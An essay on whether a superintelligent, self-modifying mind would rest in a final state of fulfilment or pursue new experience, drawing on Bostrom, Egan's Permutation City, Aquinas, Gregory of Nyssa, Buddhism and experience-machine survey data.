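# Whether a post-singularity mind would settle into one final state of fulfilment or go on seeking new experience

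## What the question asks

The question of final fulfilment concerns a mind far more capable than any human, living after a technological singularity, the supposed point at which artificial or enhanced minds surpass human intelligence. Such a mind would understand most of what there is to understand and could rewrite its own desires. It might go straight to the best condition it can reach and remain there in a terminal state, a condition that a mind enters as its fulfilment and has no wish to leave or change. Or it might choose open-ended pursuit, a life of exploring, playing and taking up new activities, problems and desires, with no last stage.

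Settling into a final state of fulfilment and continuing to seek new experience may not be opposites, because people can mean quite different things by "final". It is also easy to confuse predicting what a post-singularity mind would do with judging what would be good for it. The terms need clarifying before any argument about the question can be assessed.

### The supposed situation

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and put its powers to good use. In the "solved world" that results, human labour becomes obsolete, human effort serves no practical purpose, and human nature becomes malleable.

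Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental", a term that rests on an old distinction between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value when someone wants it for what it brings, and final value when someone wants it for its own sake. ("Final" here does not mean last in time.) Many activities have both. A woman may run to stay healthy and also because she likes running. Hammerton (2024), in his review of *Deep Utopia*, cites two of Bostrom's examples of how the instrumental value could vanish: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and brain editing that installs knowledge and skills without study. The runner would then have only her enjoyment as a reason to run. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of nearly every other practical reason for effort "deep redundancy". He compares thinking about such a world to running a particle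 accelerator, because the extreme conditions reveal what people's values consist of.

The question rests on three assumptions, one of which is superintelligence. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch starts from a working definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. This definition covers only ability, not what the intellect wants, and it fits both a machine built from scratch and a person who has grown into a superintelligence.

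*New Book Summary*, a digest of Bostrom's book, describes technological maturity as a civilisation having close to the maximum physically possible control over nature, with some limits remaining. If a civilisation has reached this point, its minds no longer have one everyday reason not to settle down, which is that future technology might make something much better possible.

Autopotency is a mind's full power to inspect and rewrite itself, including its desires and moods. The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who credits the word to Bostrom, defines it in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) as total self-awareness combined with total self-modification. People today have to search for a life that suits them, but an autopotent mind could choose a life for any reason or none, then change itself to suit it.

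Bostrom's book considers only human beings. Arena Magazine's review, *a solved world*, objects that he never explores how any other kind of mind would fare at technological maturity. Fiction offers a better example of a mind that has kept some human memories but little else of human nature.

### Peer and the table legs

Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) follows Peer, who was once a man called David Hawthorne. Peer is now a Copy, which is software that simulates a scanned human brain and body. He and his companion Kate run secretly on spare computing capacity inside the City, the meeting place of a society of immortal Copies called the Elysians. The Elysians' artificial universe keeps growing, which supplies ever more computing power. By the main episode, Peer and Kate have lived this way for about seven thousand years.

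Peer is at his lathe, making table legs. He has 162,329 of them in his warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. He arranged to feel this way through his exoself, a non-conscious supervisory program that can adjust any part of the model of his brain. Every few decades it imposes a new vocation on him at random, along with a wholehearted passion for it. Before the table legs, he read through the library's higher mathematics and contributed new results to group theory. Before that, he wrote over three hundred comic operas and staged most of them, with puppets as both performers and audience. Before the operas, he spent sixty-seven years studying the structure and biochemistry of the brain, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction. He knows that the next change is overdue and that he will probably abandon the workshop before he reaches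 his target.

Replying to Egan in *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky takes the table legs as a sign that Peer has used up everything better. A reader commenting under the essay attributes them to chance, which fits Egan's wording more closely.

In a much earlier scene, Peer climbs down the mirrored wall of an infinitely tall skyscraper. He has already edited out any need for food, sleep, sex, company or even a change of scenery. When he tires, he rests for a minute, feels completely fresh and climbs on. He could continue for centuries, and the climb is "the purest joy he could imagine". He stops only because Kate calls him away.

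In ordinary human life, repetition wears contentment down and discontent pushes people to try something else, so a person who stays put is probably content and a person who moves on probably was not. Peer does not fit this pattern. On the skyscraper he does the same thing endlessly and is happy. At the lathe he is also happy, but he will change because a program will change him, not because he is dissatisfied. Kate has the same power over her own moods, yet her life changes and she is mostly not content with it. She drifts between sculpture and watching the Elysians, with a decade or two of aimless depression in between.

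Kate thinks something has gone badly wrong with Peer. She calls his vocations "prosthetic interests" and asks why he cannot be selective about his pursuits, let himself grow bored with some and move on. Peer answers that her dissatisfaction is a choice, as deliberate and arbitrary as anything he imposes on himself. Neither disputes that he is fully content, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

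### Four meanings of "one final state"

Peer tells Kate that his scheme is perfect and asks how he could improve on it. In one sense he has reached a final state, but his life still changes completely every few decades. A mind's state is final if something about the mind no longer changes, and that something could be at least four different things.

1. The experience. The mind holds a single unchanging experience, say one moment of bliss, and nothing different ever follows.
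2. The sequence. The mind runs through a loop, a stretch of differing experiences that ends where it began and starts over. Peer's climb, with its cycle of effort and recovery, comes close. A loop can last a minute or ten thousand years, and if the mind forgets each round as it ends, every round can feel like the first.
3. The rule. A fixed procedure generates content that keeps changing. Peer's exoself works this way. So does the schedule he once offered Kate as a joke: contemplate the number one for a hundred years, the number two for the next hundred, and so on, expanding the mind whenever the numbers grow too big to hold.
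4. The values. What the mind wants for its own sake stays the same, while its activities in the service of those wants stay open. A mind might care about understanding and friendship forever and never live the same century twice. Peer has a trace of this, since his interest in Kate is one of the "few invariants" he has chosen to keep, although at the time of the table legs he has not seen her for almost ten years.

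The unchanging experience and the loop are alternatives to open-ended pursuit. A mind in either condition cannot take up a new activity, and all its future experiences are of kinds it has already had.

A mind can keep the same values and still go on seeking new experience. A mathematician who always cares about proof can keep proving new theorems as long as there are more to prove. Open-ended pursuit requires new desires as well as new activities, but a new desire can grow out of an old value, as when someone who loves music develops a craving for an instrument she had never heard of before.

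A fixed rule is compatible with open-ended pursuit as long as it keeps producing new activities and desires, as Peer's rule does when it gives him neurology, then opera, then group theory. Whether it can continue to do so depends partly on things outside the rule. Suppose that each state of the mind and its surroundings determines the next, and that only *N* different states are possible. Within *N* steps the whole system must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats exactly, though the loop may be far too long for anyone inside to notice. A random rule like Peer's need not repeat in the same order, but still only *N* states are available to it. Peer thinks that immortality would be meaningless in a machine with finitely many states, and he relies on the City's growth to keep him out of one. A separate question is how different two activities must be for the later one to count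 as new. Table leg 162,329 is a different piece of wood from table leg 162,328, but making it may not count as a new activity.

A wise mind could converge on fixed values and still keep doing new things, so an argument for convergence does not show that it would ever stop. Nor is the emptiness of unchanging bliss, if someone could show it, by itself a reason to think that a mind's deepest values should keep changing.

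### Doing, being best and lasting

Someone who asks whether such a mind would settle down may want a prediction, a value judgement, or an estimate of how long a given state would last.

What the mind would do depends on its motives and design, and its intelligence may reveal little about either. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses "final goals" to mean an agent's ultimate objectives and discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. If the thesis is right, knowing only that a mind is superintelligent is not enough to predict whether it would pursue bliss, theorems or some other goal.

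The question of what would be best can be about what is good for the mind itself or about the best use of the matter and energy that sustain it. A condition can be the best one available for the mind in it even if those resources could have done more good elsewhere. Bostrom mainly considers what is good for the people who live in the solved world. Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks pleasure, beauty and challenges designed by machines might make up for whatever meaning such lives lack. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against one another. The objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who ranks a terminal state against open-ended pursuit.

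The question of what would last is about stability. A mind with no wish to leave its condition may still lose it because its machinery fails or a neighbour interferes. A condition may also persist because the mind keeps choosing it, or because of lock-in, where its values or way of life can no longer change. Peer's arrangement ends because of a crisis in Elysium, not boredom. The crisis severs the City from the rest of that universe, the City stops growing, and Peer finds himself mortal again, inside a machine with finitely many states. He opens the menu of his mental parameters, selects "clarity", and gives up the scheme he had called perfect.

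Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A mind could move toward a condition that is bad for it, as addicts do, and a mediocre condition could easily outlast an excellent one.

The answers may also differ between a single mind and a civilisation of many. A solitary autopotent mind can settle without anyone else's agreement, but in a population some goods depend on what other people have. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses Bostrom's acknowledgement that even with enormous control over the physical world, not everyone can have positional goods such as first place in a contest. If winning is part of somebody's best condition, a civilisation cannot put all its members into their best conditions at once.

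A civilisation and its members can also differ in whether they settle. Every member might stay in a private, unchanging bliss while the civilisation kept creating new members with new kinds of bliss. Or the members might lead restless and varied lives under institutions that had not changed for a million years. In Egan's Elysium, a few founders withdraw into private worlds and contact no one, while others hold meetings, form factions and follow fashions.

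Even the distinction between one mind and many may fail for an autopotent mind. At the end of the novel, Peer decides that he has only ever been "an endless series of people", joined by a faint thread of memory, and that there is no reason to go on spreading these people out in time. He proposes to become a thousand or a million of them at once, so that Kate will have company. Kate tells him this would simply be dying. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, a study of the novel, accepts that Peer may have crossed the line between transforming himself and dying. But if Peer is right about what he is, then what looked like the table-leg carver's one long, varied life was many shorter lives, each spent contentedly in a single occupation.

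## Fulfilment as rest and fulfilment as endless progress

Long before anyone imagined a singularity, philosophers and theologians asked what life would be like for a god, an angel or a soul in heaven, with no needs to meet or obstacles to overcome. Some thought a perfected mind would find fulfilment at rest in a single perfect activity, and others thought it would advance for ever. Most of them took God's existence for granted, but they made claims about desire and activity that a reader can test without sharing their religion.

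### Activities that are complete at every moment

A mind in its final state of fulfilment could still be active, as a distinction in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* helps to show. Aristotle calls a process like building a house a "movement". It aims at a result and is over when the result arrives, so someone who is building a house has not yet built it. He calls an activity like seeing or understanding an "actuality". Its end is present from the start, so someone who is seeing something has already seen it. Myles Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* that this passage does not fit the overall plan of the book it appears in. That is a reason for caution about its place in Aristotle's system, but the distinction can still be a good one.

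Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at every moment, unlike a temple, which is incomplete until it is fully built. A pleasure would therefore not become more complete by lasting longer.

Earlier in the same work, Aristotle asks why nothing pleases human beings all the time. He answers that people need variety because their nature is not simple. It contains more than one element, and what suits one goes against another. A being with a simple nature would always find the same activity most pleasant, which is why his god enjoys a single, unchanging pleasure for ever.

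An autopotent mind might be able to remove the division, but Aristotle's argument shows only that a simple being would not need variety. A complex mind that made itself simple might lose goods that depend on having several capacities at once. A pleasure can also be complete at every moment without being worth prolonging, since its completeness gives the mind no particular reason to stay in it for a million years, even if it gives no reason to leave.

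The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses Aristotle's distinction in *Midlife* (2017). He calls an activity "telic", from the Greek *telos* (goal), if it has a built-in point of completion, as walking home does. An activity is "atelic" if it has no such point, as with going for a stroll, which you can stop but not finish. Setiya worries about people who live entirely by projects. Until such a person succeeds, she lacks what she wants, and once she succeeds, the project that gave her life direction is over. He advises her to find more value in atelic activities, such as spending time with friends or thinking about philosophy, which she has in full whenever she is doing them.

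A mind could therefore stay fully active forever with nothing left to finish. Friends might talk for a thousand years without pursuing any goal. The kind of activity would stay the same, though its content might vary endlessly. In other cases, such as gazing at one thing, the content stays the same too. In Egan's novel, Peer's climb down the infinite skyscraper is atelic, since there is no ground to reach, while his plan to carve two hundred thousand table legs is telic. He is equally content with both. So a mind that likes atelic activities need not settle down, and a mind that moves endlessly from project to project may never do anything atelic. But the distinction does answer the objection that eternal rest would be a kind of sleep.

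### Aquinas on happiness that cannot be lost

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), bases his theory of heaven on Aristotle. He argues that happiness must be an "operation", the exercise of a power, because an unused power is incomplete, like knowledge of geometry in someone who isn't thinking about it. Happiness can only be an operation that remains within the agent and perfects it, such as feeling, understanding or willing, and not one that changes something outside the agent, such as burning or cutting. In this life, sleep and other business interrupt these inner operations, but in heaven, Aquinas thinks, the mind unites with God in "one, continual, everlasting operation".

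Aquinas argues that nobody is perfectly happy while something remains to desire and seek. The intellect seeks to know what things are, and when it knows an effect, it wants to know the cause. Someone who sees an eclipse without knowing what produces it will wonder and inquire until he knows the nature of the cause. Likewise, a mind that knew only that the created world has a first cause would still want to know what that cause is, so its inquiry could end only when it saw God's essence.

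In *The Attainment of Beatitude*, a later part of the same work, Aquinas asks whether anyone could lose this happiness. He answers with one argument about security and another about the will.

The argument about security starts from the idea that perfect happiness satisfies every desire and excludes every evil. People naturally want to keep the good they have. They would be troubled if they feared losing it and sad if they were certain of losing it, so a perfectly happy person must believe that she will never lose it. This belief must be true, because error is itself an evil for an intellect and she could not be perfectly happy if she were mistaken.

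By this standard Peer was never perfectly happy, even in his most contented centuries, because he relied on the City's growth, which was going to stop. Some readers will find the standard too strict. The argument gives a condition for perfect happiness but does not settle whether anything meets it.

The argument about the will is more useful for understanding a terminal state. According to Aquinas, a person gives up a good either because she finds it insufficient and wants something better, or because it comes with something unwelcome that turns her against it. He argues that the vision of God has neither fault, so nobody who has it can want to be without it. He accepts that the will is free to choose among means, but denies that it can reject happiness itself. He also rules out losing the vision in other ways. God would take it away only as a punishment for sin, but those who see God cannot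 sin, and no other agent has the power to break their union with God.

Aquinas argues elsewhere that the vision of God can never become tedious, because nothing is tedious while we still view it with wonder, and no created mind fully comprehends God, so the wonder never ends. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about the eclipse, in which wonder is a desire for missing knowledge and must end before anyone can be perfectly happy.

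The best way to reconcile the two is to suppose that Aquinas means different kinds of wonder. The observer of the eclipse wants something he does not have, while the souls in heaven want only to keep seeing what is already in front of them. Aquinas can say this because he distinguishes seeing God's essence from comprehending it, which only God does. But this leaves open whether a mind could know there was more in God than it grasped and not want to grasp more.

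### Gregory's endless ascent

Nearly nine centuries before Aquinas, the Greek bishop Gregory of Nyssa took the opposite view in *Life of Moses*. He was interpreting an episode in Exodus in which Moses, who has already met God many times, asks God to show himself as if they had never met. God tells him that nobody can see his face and live, but lets Moses see his back. In the part translated as *Moses and the Vision of God*, Gregory claims that God grants the request by refusing it, because truly seeing God consists in never ceasing to desire him. He compares Moses to a traveller following a guide, who sees the guide's back and would soon be heading the wrong way if he tried to look the guide in the face.

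Gregory bases this reading on the premise that a good thing ends only where its opposite begins, as life ends where death begins. God has no opposite, so God's goodness has no limit. Anyone who wants to share in it therefore wants something unlimited, and Gregory concludes that the desire "necessarily has no stopping place". He also claims that exertion towards virtue enlarges the capacity for it, whereas most exertion tires people out. Moses, for example, repeatedly fills himself to capacity and is still thirsty.

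Gregory thinks Moses can keep moving forward without being restless. In the Exodus story God sets Moses on a rock, and Gregory takes this to mean that standing still and moving forward can be the same thing. He compares an unstable person to a man climbing a sand dune, who takes long strides but keeps sliding back to the bottom. A man on rock can climb because his footing is firm. In the terms of the last section, Moses has final values but no final experience, because he always wants the same thing and there is always more of it.

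### Whether a finite mind can be full

Both men believe that God is infinite and that no finite mind can take in all of God at once, but they draw opposite conclusions. In *Imagine That*, Dillard (2016) identifies the premise Gregory needs, that a finite creature would have to become infinite to share as fully as possible in an infinite good. Dillard doubts this, and asks the reader to imagine an empty glass lowered into a limitless ocean. Once full, the glass holds as much of the ocean as it can. A soul might likewise be full of God while infinitely more of God lay outside it.

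In *The Attainment of Beatitude*, Aquinas says that some souls enjoy God more than others because they are better disposed to, but none of them lacks any good that it should desire. He adds that learning about things other than God would not make them any happier.

Gregory replies that each filling enlarges the glass, so it can always hold more. He also denies Aquinas's claim that a creature can see God's essence directly. Apart from that theological disagreement, the question remains whether the mind's capacity has a limit. A mind that reaches such a limit can be full and gain nothing further, while a mind whose capacity can grow without bound can be full at every moment and still hold more at the next.

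There is also a possibility in between. Suppose that a mind's capacity grows by half a unit in the first age, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. It never stops growing, but its total growth never reaches one unit:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots+\frac{1}{2^n}=1-\frac{1}{2^n}<1$$

After ten ages the mind has made more than 99.9 per cent of all the progress it will ever make. Its progress would never end, but for nearly all of eternity it would be very slow. For anyone who prefers progress to rest, the size of each step therefore matters, as well as whether there is always another step.

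Dillard doubts that Gregory can take the growing glass literally. Anything that grows as the glass does has parts, and anything with parts can break up, whereas Gregory believes that the soul has no parts and is immortal. Dillard then tries replacing the glass with a mathematical rule, such as the one that defines the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but finds that this fails too, because the series is already infinite and nothing in it grows. He suggests reading Gregory's doctrine as an imaginative exercise for people who want to become better, though he does not claim to have proved it incoherent.

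The point about parts is not a problem for a mind made of software, which has parts and can add more. The point about the series seems weak in itself. A growing mind is like a list of even numbers that someone is writing out by following the rule, which is always finite but keeps growing, while the series itself does not grow. It is harder to say whether the mind at the end of a long expansion would be the same individual, as Peer's doubts about his own survival showed.

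An autopotent mind would thus at first be closer to Gregory's Moses than to Aquinas's souls. If it faced an inexhaustible good and could enlarge itself, it would have no reason to treat its present size as final. But enlargement takes matter and energy. If only a finite amount of either is within reach, the mind can grow only to a certain size, after which its capacity would be fixed, like that of Aquinas's souls.

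Another of Aquinas's objections to endless progress is that someone who still has something to seek is not yet perfectly happy. This seems too strong. A woman halfway through a novel she loves wants to know what happens next, but she doesn't wish she had already finished it. Seeking spoils happiness only when one wants now what one cannot have now. Gregory's Moses does ask for something he cannot have, the sight of God's face, but a mind could look forward to the next step without resenting the wait.

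### Progress without a destination

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes denied that the "utmost aim" and "greatest good" of the old moral philosophers exist. He described happiness in this life as "a continual progress of the desire from one object to another", in which each success is only a step towards the next. He thought a person whose desires had come to an end could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. This progress differs from that of Gregory's Moses, who climbs towards one thing, because Hobbes gives no reason to think that the next object of desire will be better than the last, or even lie in the same direction.

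Hobbes gives several reasons why desire continues. One is that the human body is always changing, so the same things cannot always arouse the same appetites. Another is that people want to secure the means of satisfying their future desires as well as to enjoy something once. He says this leads them to seek power after power, because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more.

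Neither explanation easily applies to a post-singularity mind. Such a mind could hold its own constitution steady, and if it were already as secure as physics allows, acquiring more would not make it safer. Hobbes's remaining claim is that a life without desire is no life at all. If "desire" includes wanting to go on with what one is doing, the claim may well be true, but Aquinas's souls have such desires. If it means wanting something one does not yet have, Hobbes needs to explain why a person wholly absorbed in a piece of music is not alive. He also limits his claim to the happiness of "this life". In an earlier chapter he says that we shall know the joys of heaven only when we have them, and he calls the theologians' term "beatifical vision" unintelligible.

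The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gives a religious argument and a psychological one for endless progress. In the last section of *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714), he agrees with Gregory that the highest happiness can never be complete, because God is infinite and no one can know him entirely. He adds that happiness should consist in a perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections, because a complete enjoyment that left nothing to desire would dull the mind.

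Leibniz's remark about dullness anticipates modern arguments that immortality would become tedious. It depends on how minds are built, not on God. Leibniz may be right about human beings, whose attention fades when nothing changes, but Aristotle's god has no such weakness, and a mind that could redesign itself might remove it.

### If there is no infinite object

A post-singularity mind might have no God to contemplate, so it matters how much of each argument still holds if every available good is finite.

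A weaker form of Aquinas's argument about the will still holds. A mind has no reason to leave its condition if that condition includes nothing unwelcome and no better one is available. A mind at technological maturity might be in such a condition, but it could still lack something, because it could long for something impossible. It could edit out the longing, but Aquinas would not call the result perfect happiness, because the mind would have reduced its desires to fit what it had.

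Aquinas's other arguments are weaker. No physical machine could guarantee that it would never fail, so a mind running on one could at best be very confident of keeping its happiness. A sufficiently capable mind might also fully comprehend a finite object. It would then stop wondering at the object, and his reason for thinking that the contemplation could never become tedious would no longer apply.

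Gregory's argument depends even more on the infinite. Without it, desire no longer has to continue for ever. Mathematics may not be an adequate replacement, because although there is no last theorem, an infinite number of theorems isn't necessarily infinitely good. In Gregory's ascent, each stage is better than the last, whereas a mind might go on finding new theorems for ever without finding better ones.

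Part of Gregory's reasoning still holds. If there is always a better condition, a mind has no best one to go straight to, and it gives up something better wherever it stops. But if a best condition is within reach, his argument gives no reason to leave it. A defender of endless pursuit would then need to show that variety is valuable in itself, or that no single condition could be the best.

### The end of craving

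All these accounts give desire a place in happiness, whether it comes to rest in its object or keeps moving towards more. Early Buddhist texts instead seek an end to craving. In *Setting in Motion the Wheel of the Dhamma*, by tradition his first sermon, the Buddha traces suffering to craving for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence, and says that suffering ends when craving fades away completely. The usual name for this goal, "nirvana", means the going out of a flame.

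The sermon's list of cravings to give up includes the desire to go on existing, whereas Aquinas thinks that perfect happiness must be everlasting because people naturally want to keep what they have. Buddhist cosmology has gods who live in bliss for immense ages, but they still die and are reborn, so their heavens are not the goal. The Buddha also differs from Hobbes, who calls the endless movement of desire happiness, since this is much what the Buddha regards as the problem.

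In an early Buddhist discourse, the brahmin Unnabha objects that anyone who tried to use desire to abandon desire would never finish. Ananda, the Buddha's attendant, asks whether Unnabha had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire subsided once he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did. In Setiya's terms, the search for liberation is telic, so it ends when it succeeds.

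Another discourse shows how different the goal is from bliss as most people imagine it. When the monk Sariputta says that nirvana is happiness, a companion asks how it can be, since nothing is felt there. Sariputta replies that the absence of feeling is exactly what makes it happy, which is almost the opposite of the view that the universe should be filled with pleasure.

Yet a liberated person still feels and acts. The early texts say that she feels pleasure and pain while her body lasts, and the Buddha taught for some forty-five years after his awakening. The texts also distinguish craving from the wholesome intention to do something, so a person without craving can still act for a purpose. Murray Shanahan's "post-reflective" AI, which has given up thinking of itself as a separate self, draws partly on this tradition.

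An autopotent mind might try to delete its craving directly. In the Buddhist account, craving ends through understanding how it arises and what it does, so it is unclear whether a mind that had merely removed the feeling would have achieved the same thing. A mind that reached the Buddhist goal would crave neither to leave its condition nor to remain in it. It could still take up new work, as the Buddha took up teaching, without needing the work to make it happy.

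## The argument for going straight to the goal

Ananda treated the search for liberation as a walk to a park, which a person takes in order to arrive. If all exploring, playing and striving were like that walk, a mind that could be in the park at once would have no reason to set out on foot. This thought leads to an argument with four premises:

1. Exploring, playing and striving matter only for the states they bring about, such as joy, understanding or peace.
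2. A mind that understands most things gains ever less from them.
3. An autopotent mind can put itself into the best such state at once.
4. Delay forgoes value.

Therefore the mind should enter that state now and stay in it.

"Should" refers here to what would be best for the mind itself, not to what it would do.

### How the premises work together

The argument depends mainly on Premise 1. If striving has no worth of its own, and the mind can have the results without it, there is little reason to strive. Premise 2 deals with ignorance as a reason to explore. Someone who values exploration only as a means may still need to explore because she does not know which state is best. A mind that understands most things has less need to do so, although how fast new discoveries become scarce is a large question in itself.

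The cost of delay in premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the best state is worth $V$ to the mind each year, and a life of pursuit is worth $v$. A mind that waits $T$ years before entering the best state loses

$$T(V-v).$$

If $V$ is 100, $v$ is 90 and the mind waits a thousand years, it loses 10,000 units, or the value of a hundred years in the best state. It loses nothing if the pursuit is worth as much as the best state, so anyone who thinks striving is good in itself may reject premise 4 along with premise 1.

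The loss from waiting also stops growing once the mind enters its final state. For a mind with a billion years ahead of it, a small chance of finding something better can outweigh a loss of this size. Suppose another thousand years of searching had a one in fifty thousand chance of finding a state worth 101 units a year instead of 100. The expected gain over a billion years would be about 20,000 units, twice the loss from waiting. Because the mind would not resume the search once settled, a long future is a reason to be very sure before settling. The argument works only if the mind has almost nothing left to learn about which state is best.

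The word "stay" adds the assumption, absent from the premises, that the best state is still the best after a million years in it. The premises also allow the best state to be a long programme of changing experiences, so a mind could accept the argument and still have a varied life.

### Who comes close to holding it

*The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), by the British philosopher David Pearce, comes close to this argument. Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and raise well-being far above anything people now feel. But he proposes "gradients" of bliss rather than unvarying bliss, with some experiences still better than others, so that people can tell good choices from bad ones and have a motive to act. Their worst moments would be better than our best, and they could go on working and exploring.

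Pearce therefore does not draw that conclusion, but he would keep the gradients largely for the practical reason that they steer behaviour. If reliable machines looked after a mind's safety and upkeep, the mind might no longer need steering, and a hedonist would need another reason to keep the dips.

*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the full argument. It notes that boredom has been useful, for instance in driving science forward. But at some point further technology may no longer improve life enough to make up for people feeling less than perfect pleasure. People could then edit boredom out, or control when they feel it. The author also imagines perfecting everyone's genes and upbringing, and concludes that everyone would turn out identical. This causes the author some horror, but the author suspects that the horror only reflects what people are used to.

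One reader replied that people enjoy having friends who are not clones of themselves. The author answered that if we value the happiness, we could replicate it directly. This answer applies premise 1 to friendship and relies on premise 3 for the direct replication. Another reader said that people at each level of wealth discover things worth doing that poorer people never knew existed, and called the idea of a final utopia a distraction. The author answered that we value new experiences because we would be bored without them, and that other forms of life might not be.

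A reader who counts creativity among his ultimate values called a steady state morally equivalent to death. He and the author argued about whether mathematics contains endless interesting problems. When the author asked whether he would choose to feel exactly the same thrill directly if the exciting truths ran out, he said he would literally prefer to die.

The answer shows that the author and the reader disagreed all along about the value of the thrill, not about premise 2. The author thinks the thrill is the point of discovery, while the reader thinks it is a response to discovery and is worth little without it. Knowing how much mathematics remains could not settle this disagreement.

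### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tests whether people care about more than how their lives feel. He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes on your brain. Inside, you would believe it was really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

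His later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, closes some loopholes. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Everyone else can have one, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. A random device can supply uncertainty.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasures and pains make a life better or worse for the person living it. It bears less directly on premise 1, because people can refuse to plug in for different reasons. One person might refuse because she wants to write a novel, not just feel as if she had. Another might refuse because he wants to know the truth about his situation. Only the would-be novelist disagrees with premise 1, because being in touch with reality is itself a state, and a mind could be in that state while striving for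 nothing, like Aquinas's souls in heaven.

Nozick gives both reasons, then imagines two further machines. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. A result machine would make any difference you wanted to the real world. Nozick thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living your life for you. An autopotent mind at technological maturity would in effect have all three machines. If Nozick is right, it could have every experience, trait and result it wanted and still have a reason to do something itself.

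### What the surveys found

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, and later philosophers used surveys to collect such reactions. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports an August 2012 survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality.

Opponents of hedonism usually argue that most people refuse the experience machine because reality matters to them in itself, and that the best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them. But some people refuse for worse reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Weijers's finding that 34 per cent of those who refused had ignored the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent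 such mistakes, since Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your life so far has been a computer program. You can unplug, or stay and forget that he ever came.

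De Brigard gave versions of this story to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version. When the story did not describe the life outside, 54 per cent chose to leave the machine. When they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, only 13 per cent chose to leave. When they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result for the reversed machine in general, but that figure belongs to the prison version.)

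If contact with reality mattered as much to people as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have wanted to leave the machine. The Monaco result is especially hard for him to explain, because half the students turned down both reality and a fortune. In his chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still takes such results as evidence against the value of reality, and he adds risk aversion as another influence on people's choices.

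Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, people would be as reluctant to leave the machine as to enter it. About 84 per cent of Weijers's students refused to enter, but only 46 per cent of De Brigard's students chose to stay when they knew nothing about the life outside. The groups and the stories were different, so the comparison is rough, but something besides status quo bias seems to have made people prefer reality.

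Weijers tried to take habit out of the choice altogether. He told students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside the effects on other people. About 55 per cent said the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, puts the sample at 82, but Weijers's own notes have 77, and 42 out of 77 gives exactly the reported 54.5 per cent.)

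Support for the machine was thus about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris scenario than in Nozick's original. Weijers (2018) breaks the difference into steps in *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk. Removing distracting features of the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce that bias. On these figures, status quo bias explains a good part of the refusals, but probably not most.

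People also worry about losing those they love. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have had to abandon all their relationships to leave the machine, so their wish to stay may have had little to do with habit. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers surveyed American adults he recruited online. Of 140 people who read a tidied version of Nozick's story, 42 per cent said that plugging in would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all decided to enter machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Of this group, 68 per cent favoured plugging in. Many people therefore seem to value reality in large part because of the people they share it with.

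### When pleasure is equal

In most of these surveys, the machine offers much more pleasure than reality does. Rowland argues that this makes them poor tests of hedonism. A person could believe that reality is good for us but that a great deal of pleasure is better, and so choose the machine without being a hedonist. De Brigard's figures fit this view, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco.

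Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy and long, and Boris had already had half of his best experiences in each. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

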